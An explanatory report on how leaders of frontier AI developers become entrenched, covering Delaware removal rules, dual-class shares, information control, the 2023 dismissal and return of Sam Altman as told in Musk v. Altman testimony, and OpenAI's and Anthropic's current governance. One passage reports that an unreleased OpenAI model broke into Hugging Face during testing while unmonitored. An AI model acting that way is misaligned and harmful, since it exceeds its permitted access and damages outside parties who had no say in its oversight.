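# Entrenchment of leaders at frontier AI developers and its effect on safety

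## What entrenchment means and who can remove a chief executive

Entrenchment is a leader's practical security from removal by the people formally entitled to remove them. The board of directors can still legally dismiss an entrenched chief executive, but in practice it either cannot do so or is unwilling to accept the consequences. Entrenchment comes in degrees because those consequences can range from a week of bad press to the loss of the company.

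Entrenchment has become a pressing issue at the developers of the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A few people at each company decide when to release a powerful model. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

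### The ordinary chain of removal

In an ordinary US company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets the detailed rules.

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board directs the company's business, and the board or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) set the terms on which officers, including the chief executive, hold their posts. Unless the company's rules require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can act for the whole board. So on a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive.

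Shareholders can remove directors, but this is slower than a board dismissing its chief executive. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. Directors without special protection also face election every year, as *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), an article on Delaware's removal rules, explains. Only shareholders can remove a director, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, and Delaware's Court of Chancery applied that rule in 2010 when it struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink a company's board. The other directors can dismiss a chief executive who sits on the board, as many do, but they cannot take away the board seat, so the dismissed executive may go on voting at the meetings that choose a successor.

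Employees, customers and the public have no place in this chain. Whatever influence they have, they exert by leaving, complaining or lobbying.

The two links can also conflict, as they did in *Klaassen v. Allegro*, a Delaware case decided by Judge Laster (2013). Eldon Klaassen ran Allegro Development Corporation and held nearly all of its common stock, which gave him a majority of the votes. The board dismissed him anyway and installed a replacement. Klaassen then signed a written consent (a way for shareholders to vote without a meeting) that purported to remove two directors and fill three board seats, and he asked the court to declare that he was still chief executive. A chief executive who controls the shareholder vote has power over the directors who oversee him, so a board that wants to remove him has to expect him to try to replace its members.

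### Blocking the chain with votes

*Supervoting shares* carry more votes than ordinary shares, so their holders can control a company while owning little of it. A company with such shares has a *dual-class* structure. For example, if a founder owns 10% of a company through shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder casts about 53% of the votes.

These structures used to be unusual. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among the technology companies, 15 of 31 did.

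A *sunset* is a rule that ends special voting rights after a set time or event. For example, a founder's ten-vote shares might become one-vote shares ten years after the company goes public. Anthropic's sunset depends instead on how many of its founders remain.

A *staggered board* is one whose members are elected in groups in different years, so that shareholders cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. Delaware allows up to three groups. If nine directors serve three-year terms and three seats come up each year, an investor with 60% of the votes needs two annual elections to win a majority of the board. Shareholders cannot easily shorten the wait, because the Delaware Code lets them remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Cause roughly means misconduct, not a disagreement over strategy. Staggered boards became popular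 as a defence against hostile takeovers. They work because few bidders will hold an offer open for the thirteen months that can separate one annual meeting from the next. They protect a chief executive only indirectly, by protecting directors who might otherwise lose their seats for keeping that person on.

*Supermajority rules* require more than a simple majority for a decision. For example, if a company's bylaws require seven of nine directors to dismiss the chief executive, three loyal directors can keep the chief executive in office. In Delaware, Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Court of Chancery held that a bylaw could not require two-thirds of the votes for shareholders to remove directors, because the state's corporation statute gives that power to a majority. But the same statute expressly lets bylaws require a supermajority for directors' votes, including votes to dismiss the chief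 executive.

A company's charter can also let one class of stock elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. This entrenches a founder who holds that stock, but it can have the opposite effect if an independent body holds it.

### Blocking the chain without votes

Directors who have every vote they need may still be unable to act. Three circumstances matter most, and no charter mentions them.

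*Information control* is a leader's power to decide what the board learns, when, and from whom. A board cannot act on a problem it has not heard about, and it will hesitate to act on one that only the chief executive can explain. For example, a chief executive could have all safety reports sent to his own office and forward only the reassuring ones. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers and employees tell them, so a board that hears mainly from the chief executive has little legal reason to look further.

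*Key-person dependence* is a company's reliance on one or a few people whose departure would cause heavy losses of staff, money or partners. The larger the expected losses, the harder it is for a conscientious director to vote for dismissal, even with good grounds. For example, half the research staff might hold offers from a rival and say they will leave if the chief executive does. Anthropic's stock market prospectus lists a similar risk to shareholders, its chief executive's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

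*Investor ties* are financial and personal links that lead investors to defend a particular leader. Such investors may have great influence over whether the leader stays, even without a vote, because the company needs more funding from them. For example, a fund that has backed a founder's last three companies might tell the board that it will withhold a promised $5 billion if the founder leaves.

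These circumstances reinforce one another. Investors defend a leader partly because they believe the staff would otherwise leave, and the staff may threaten to leave partly because they expect investors to side with the leader. Unlike supervoting shares, these circumstances can also disappear quickly after a scandal or a bad year. Anyone who reads only the governing documents will therefore wrongly judge some leaders to be removable and others, perhaps less often, to be secure.

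### Insulation from investors and security against everyone

*Insulation* is protection from one particular source of pressure, such as shareholders. A leader may be insulated from one overseer and removable by another. A founder who holds 60% of the votes is entrenched if nobody else can change the board. Suppose a second founder's investors have no votes, but an independent trust picks most of the directors and hears directly from the safety staff. That founder is just as insulated from investors, but the board could still remove them.

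Some designers of AI companies want the second arrangement for safety. Investors gain when a product ships early, and most of the damage from a disastrous release would fall on other people, so a board that answers only to investors has reason to punish delay. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report that KSL carried in October 2026, describes Anthropic as having insulated itself from investor pressure to pursue what it believes is best for humanity.

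But insulation from investors helps only if whoever gains the freedom is more careful than the investors would have been. Investors sometimes want caution too, since they dislike lawsuits and scandals, and if they have no power over a reckless leader, one of the few restraints on that leader is gone. Much therefore depends on whether some other overseer remains, and companies have tried two legal tools to ensure that one does.

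A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. For example, the directors of a drug maker with this status may sell a vaccine at cost in poor countries even if shareholders would earn more from a higher price. Anthropic has this form, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, lists stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit as the things its directors must weigh. OpenAI's business has had the same form since October 2025. The status changes what directors must consider, but by itself it gives no outsider the power to remove them.

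A *mission guardian* supplies that power. It is a body without a profit motive, such as a foundation or trust, that can override investors to protect a company's purpose. For example, a charity that earns nothing from a water company's profits can replace the company's board if the company stops serving villages. Two examples at AI developers are the *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the *OpenAI Foundation*, a nonprofit that appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's business.

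Neither fits the definition perfectly. The Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's business, and many of its directors also sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would make its oversight weaker than its formal powers suggest.

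### Financial risk-taking and external harm

Finance researchers have long studied whether entrenched leaders take more risk, but they use "risk" narrowly to mean *financial risk-taking*, which is making choices that make a company's returns more variable, such as a drug company staking all its cash on a single trial. *External harm* is damage to people outside the company that the company does not fully pay for. For example, a factory saves money by dumping solvent into a river, and the town downstream pays to clean its water.

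A decision can lower a developer's financial risk while raising the risk to people outside the company, or the reverse. A developer that skips a month of safety testing gets its revenue sooner and more predictably, but is more likely to harm outsiders. One that holds a model back for a year to reduce that danger may be risking the company's survival if its rivals move faster. A study showing that secure managers prefer steady profits would therefore not show whether they would skip the testing or delay the model.

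The public's expected loss from a company's risks can far exceed its shareholders'. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion, and the other $9 billion falls on the public. A leader who weighed only the shareholders' losses would count a tenth of the harm. Insurance would not cover the difference. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as Nolan reports, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

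In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI has since made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. OpenAI would have paid for the monitoring, but the break-in harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in whether the model was monitored.

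Findings about financial risk apply to external harm to the extent that the harm also hurts the company, through lawsuits, regulators or departing customers. If a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, a leader who is cautious with money will also be cautious with other people's safety. That connection weakens as the damage gets larger and harder to trace.

Much of the evidence on entrenchment comes from *natural experiments*, which use an outside change, such as a new law, to compare affected companies with unaffected ones. For example, a researcher might compare companies in a state that made hostile takeovers harder with companies in a neighbouring state that did not, before and after the change. Share prices and accounts are the easiest outcomes to collect, so these studies tend to measure company performance rather than effects on the public. Ritter's figures have the same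 limit. He found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, which benefited their shareholders but doesn't show whether anyone else was better or worse off.

### Who makes the final call on a release

At an AI developer, the person whose job is at stake may also decide whether a dangerous product ships. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, makes this explicit. Under the policy, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

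At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each model's test results, judges whether the safeguards are adequate and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it.

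OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It can demand reports and review decisions, which the board may reverse, and an agreement with California's attorney general gives it explicit authority to halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the nonprofit's oversight of OpenAI, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested delays twice. The committee is a real check, but if it depends on leadership for its reports, leadership could control what it learns. And if nobody can remove the chief executive, the committee may have to overrule the same person again with the next model.

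The stakes have risen since OpenAI wrote the policy. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* placed Astra at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the procedure may change, though in November Stokel-Walker still described the final decision as the chief executive's.

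Anthropic's prospectus details who elects which directors. But Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model.

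## How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and why he returned

No voting rule protected Sam Altman from dismissal in November 2023. He held no supervoting shares, and he had told the US Senate that year that he owned no equity in OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors could dismiss him without asking any investor, including Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion (Confino, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, 2023). They dismissed him on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving.

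A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI's directors chose and removed one another. The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Removing Altman required four votes, and he and Brockman were unlikely to support it, so all four of the other directors had to agree.

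### The trial and its verdict

Much of the public evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making company without his knowledge, and he asked the court to remove both men from their posts. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Most of the people involved in Altman's dismissal testified, some in court and some in recorded depositions, and lawyers introduced private texts and emails as exhibits.

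Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May because he had sued too late. The nine jurors decided this unanimously in less than two hours, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the deadline was three years and that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, or whether Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival, as OpenAI argued in its defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

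The jury did not have to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman or whether he had lied to it. Witnesses testified under oath on both points, but no court has made a finding on either.

Nearly every witness also had an interest to protect. Musk owns a competitor, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who criticised Altman, works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that led to them losing their board seats. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever have since founded their own AI companies. Altman was defending his job, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was defending a company that Musk had also sued. An account is therefore more credible when witnesses with opposed interests agree on it.

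### What the directors say they did not know

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

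The directors also learned indirectly that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. Toner said in her deposition, excerpted in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, that people at a dinner had asked D'Angelo about the fund's structure. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned of Altman's ownership in the exchange that followed. Altman had been sitting on the board as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. He has said that he did not benefit from the fund, according to a newsletter summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

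A lawyer asked McCauley about six incidents in her deposition, and she confirmed that each had contributed to Altman's dismissal. Some of the evidence for these incidents was given under oath, and some comes from the newsletter or from a podcast interview that Toner gave in 2024, which Fortune (2024) reported.

| Incident that McCauley confirmed under oath | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | Toner, sworn: he contributed significantly to the deadlock and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds |
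| He told the board that a safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Newsletter, unsworn: the panel had approved one |
| He did not tell the board about a GPT-4 test in India that had no safety review | Newsletter, unsworn: Microsoft ran the test |
| He did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | Toner and Zilis, sworn |
| He falsely claimed McCauley had said that Toner should leave the board | Toner's podcast interview, unsworn: he lied to other directors to push her out |
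| He falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review | Murati, sworn |

The safety panel in these incidents was the deployment safety board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release. The claim about the lawyers has the firmest support because Murati heard it directly from Altman. She testified that he had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the panel. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She described the difference mildly, as a "misalignment", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

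Her testimony supports the claim that Altman misstated the lawyers' position, but it does not establish the allegation by Musk's lawyers that the model skipped its review. Sutskever, who included the episode in his memo to the directors, admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He based that opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume.

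The episode also shows that a chief executive can control information by misinforming another executive. A false statement to Murati, the chief technology officer, could have kept a model away from the safety panel without any director knowing. The directors found out only because she kept screenshots and passed them on.

Toner also said that Altman had tried to influence who sat on the board. In April 2023 he emailed the directors to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest. The board had already agreed that only training competing models would disqualify a director, and D'Angelo's company sold access to other firms' language models but did not train its own. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. She also said that Altman had wanted to donate several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign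 of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea after three directors objected.

Altman denied under oath that he had deceived anyone, saying that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, reminded him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He also disputed that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

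These denials were general, and four overlapping sworn accounts contradict them, including two from executives who later backed Altman's return. He therefore likely kept the board poorly informed, whatever his motive. The separate accusation that he deliberately lied depends on a handful of conversations that the public knows mainly from one side's account.

### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever, an OpenAI director, had wanted Altman out for at least a year before the vote. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he objected to the word "planning" because removal "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting for a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Such a board became possible when several directors left in quick succession, for reasons he could not remember.

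The independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for a memo. He wrote 52 pages, alleging on the first that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Sutskever sent the memo on Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

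Sutskever's evidence came mostly from Murati, who supplied most or all of the screenshots. She was also the only source for a claim that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. She had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had not spoken to Kwon either, or to others he named in the memo as witnesses. He said it hadn't occurred to him because he fully believed Murati. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

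The memos show how information control can affect a board. The directors doubted what the chief executive told them, so they relied on information that two of his subordinates gave them privately. They kept this channel secret to protect it, which made the information hard to check. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026).

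### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision on Friday 17 November. They said they removed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to Fortune (2023). They also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company with Altman. Nadella testified that he had no warning.

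By Saturday 18 November, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could house Altman's team, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

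That Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. He opposed the merger, though the other directors were more open to it. The talks ended almost at once.

On Sunday 19 November Altman was negotiating his return, and he and Murati exchanged 78 texts between that evening and Monday morning. Nadella also took part in the negotiation. Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that one proposed arrangement "doesn't work". At about 2:30 on Monday morning Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she answered very badly. The board had stood by its decision and chosen a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. The board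 had earlier given that post to Murati when it dismissed Altman, and by then she had used it to rehire him on her own authority.

On Monday 20 November, employees sent the board a letter threatening to resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to announce the dismissal. Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign.

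On Tuesday 21 November, Altman and Microsoft's executives texted about candidates for a new board. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive.

### Staff who would follow Altman

More than 750 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed the letter within days. They wrote that the way the board dismissed Altman had jeopardised their work and undermined the company's mission. They also objected to the board replacing Murati two days after appointing her.

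The directors had not expected this reaction. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". In the deposition that Heath excerpted, he said he changed sides because he thought "that OpenAI would be destroyed". Murati testified that the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, although she also testified that he was creating chaos and had at times deceived her and others. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later left after it dissolved her team, said she had understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to hold the company together.

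The employees also had a large financial reason to want him back. OpenAI was preparing to let staff sell shares to outside investors, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, according to news reports. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire the whole team, Lightcap estimated in a text that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion if Sutskever's vested shares were included. The lower figure averages about $32 million each for 770 people, though the shares were surely spread unevenly.

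Money cannot explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever had about $4 billion at stake and still voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity when he reversed himself. But few employees could be that indifferent, and it would have been rational for many to sign the letter even if they had doubts about Altman.

The employees never carried out their threat to leave, so nobody knows how many would have gone. Signing a letter carries little risk, and even less once most colleagues have signed. The directors had to estimate how many would actually leave while rivals were recruiting. Murati urged Nadella to publicly state his support because she feared losing researchers to Google's AI laboratory and to Musk.

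OpenAI also depended on Murati. The directors needed a chief executive the staff would accept, and she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. According to Toner, Murati said she would serve only if the board could make the decision look legitimate, and did not see, "either willfully or not", that her own support would do that. Toner also said that Murati never told her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the dismissal. The employees who signed a letter headed by Murati's name therefore didn't know that she had helped bring about the decision they were protesting.

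### Microsoft and the other investors

Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board, but it had a large stake in OpenAI's survival under people it knew. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had sent Microsoft's directors a memo in January 2023 projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI".

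OpenAI depended at least as heavily on Microsoft, which supplied the enormous computing power its models needed. When the judge asked Sutskever whether the technology could have become powerful without substantial capital, he said that without funding "there is no big computer", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft also held broad rights to OpenAI's technology, so if the staff had moved there, it would have had the researchers, the computers and a licence to the models. The directors would have been left running a charity with very few people.

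Toner testified that Nadella's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. She is probably right. Researchers who resign one by one lose their colleagues, their computing power and perhaps their equity. They lose much less if they can all move together to a company that has the computers and is discussing what to pay for their shares.

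Nadella gave a different reason for the offer. He said employees were already planning to quit, and that he did not want them to start a separate company or go to Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified. His account is compatible with Toner's, because an investor who only wants to protect its investment can still make a leader impossible to remove.

News reports at the time said that other investors, including the investment firm Thrive Capital, were pressing for Altman's return, and that some investors were exploring a lawsuit against the directors. The evidence for these claims is weaker than the evidence for Microsoft's role, which Nadella confirmed on the stand and which exhibits document message by message.

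### The new board and the outside review

Altman would return only if the old board left. He testified that he wanted a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". On 21 November he proposed three directors: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had dismissed him. The other three would lose their seats, and Altman would be chief executive but not a director.

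Texts published by GeekWire show that Microsoft's executives gave their views on candidates for the new board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Smith thought Summers was too unpredictable. Altman asked the executives whether they could live with Summers, and Nadella asked to call Summers that night. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. He testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor correctly pointed out that the outgoing directors had formally appointed the new ones, but by then the outgoing directors had almost no bargaining power.

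McCauley doubted Taylor's independence. She testified that Altman had proposed him for the board earlier that year and that, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety. Nadella had proposed mostly general business leaders because, he said, he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

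Taylor and Summers formed a committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and had not foreseen the upheaval.

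The review's conclusion is consistent with McCauley's list, even though half of the incidents on it concern safety reviews. The directors complained that Altman had given them unreliable information about those reviews, not that a particular product was dangerous. A board could lose trust in its chief executive over safety reporting without believing that any released model was unsafe. Murati likewise described her concerns as "completely management related".

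The review has two weaknesses as evidence. The committee that commissioned it consisted of directors whom Altman had put forward as a condition of his return, and OpenAI released a summary without the underlying evidence. Zilis testified that her main concern was that the firm had not told the public what had really happened. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said that he had been too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

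Altman rejoined the board in 2024. At trial, Molo asked him whether he could fire himself, since he sat on the board that oversees the chief executive. After some resistance, Altman replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." OpenAI has since adopted new rules on who can remove its leaders.

### Why the removal failed

Altman has described the episode as a case of entrenchment. In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyers played in court, he said the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. In court he added that the board had, technically, both fired and rehired him. Evidence from before the vote also points to entrenchment. Sutskever waited at least a year for a board that might act, and Toner described attempts to remove two of the four directors who eventually voted to fire Altman.

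Others blame the directors. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. Nadella called the board's handling "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Murati said the board had not followed a process that people could trust. The directors got most of their documents from one source and did not interview the people who could have confirmed them. They had no successor ready who would stay in the post. Because they explained so little, others offered their own explanations. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reports that on Sunday morning Scott was already telling colleagues at Microsoft that the real cause was Sutskever's conflict with his boss.

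But the board's poor preparation was partly a result of Altman's position. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to end the discussions if he learned of them. If the directors had warned Microsoft, questioned Kwon and Lightcap, or gauged staff opinion, Altman would probably have found out within days. He might then have won over a director, which would have ended the attempt because they needed all four votes. Their secrecy was a reasonable response to that risk, but they could still have secured a firm public commitment from Murati, who already knew about their concerns, and prepared a fuller statement for the day of the announcement.

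A third view is that the employees were right to reject a bad decision. They knew the company and worked with Altman day to day, as the independent directors did not. The board told them almost nothing about its reasons, and within a weekend the directors were discussing a merger with a competitor. Even Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, came to think standing by the decision would destroy OpenAI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman called the directors "well-meaning people on the whole" and said OpenAI "very nearly got destroyed".

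The size of the revolt is weak evidence for this view, however. The employees hadn't seen the memo, they had billions of dollars at stake, and Murati had not told them about her part in it. The revolt shows that they wanted Altman back given what they knew. And OpenAI's nonprofit existed to serve humanity, so a decision could be bad for the staff and still meet the standard the directors were supposed to apply.

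Altman was entrenched, as the term is defined here, whether or not he deserved to be removed. The board had the votes to remove him and used them, but gave way within five days because it expected the company to collapse otherwise. The directors' mistakes made the removal more damaging, though it is impossible to say by how much. A better-prepared board might have kept the support of Murati and perhaps much of the staff. But Microsoft would still have had the computers and a licence to the technology, and most employees' wealth would still have depended on investors' confidence in the company.

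The OpenAI case shows that a chief executive can be secure without special voting rights, and that a charity with full legal control can lose a contest with its own staff and main investor. Witnesses described each of the three informal mechanisms under oath, which makes them easier to recognise elsewhere. The case does not show how often these mechanisms defeat a board, because boards that never try to remove a leader leave no comparable evidence and smooth removals attract few lawsuits. It also does not show whether Altman's secure position made OpenAI's products more or less dangerous, because testimony cannot establish what another chief executive would have done with GPT-4 Turbo and later models.

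## The rules for removing leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the board employs the chief executive, and a separate body responsible for protecting the company's mission can replace the directors. Anyone who wants to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI or Dario Amodei from Anthropic can therefore try to persuade the directors to do it, or persuade that body to replace them. OpenAI adopted its current rules in October 2025, and Anthropic adopted its own when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

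### OpenAI's two boards

In 2023 a single board governed both OpenAI's nonprofit and its business, and the votes of four of its six members were enough to dismiss Altman. A restructuring in October 2025 split that role between two boards. The business became a public benefit corporation with its own directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose the directors of the business. The Foundation controls the business through this right of appointment rather than through its minority stake.

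California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, could have challenged the change. OpenAI signed a memorandum with his office. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum lets the Foundation keep the authority to appoint and remove every director of the business, and lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

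Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks these terms are stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants. Jesse Fried, a law professor who has studied mission guardians, doubts that the terms will last. He told Fortune (2026) that Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," and that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes to the agreement if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

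A more immediate problem is that the two boards have mostly the same members. In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Altman, were also the voting directors of the business. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, became a Foundation director in September 2026 and attends the business's board as a nonvoting observer.

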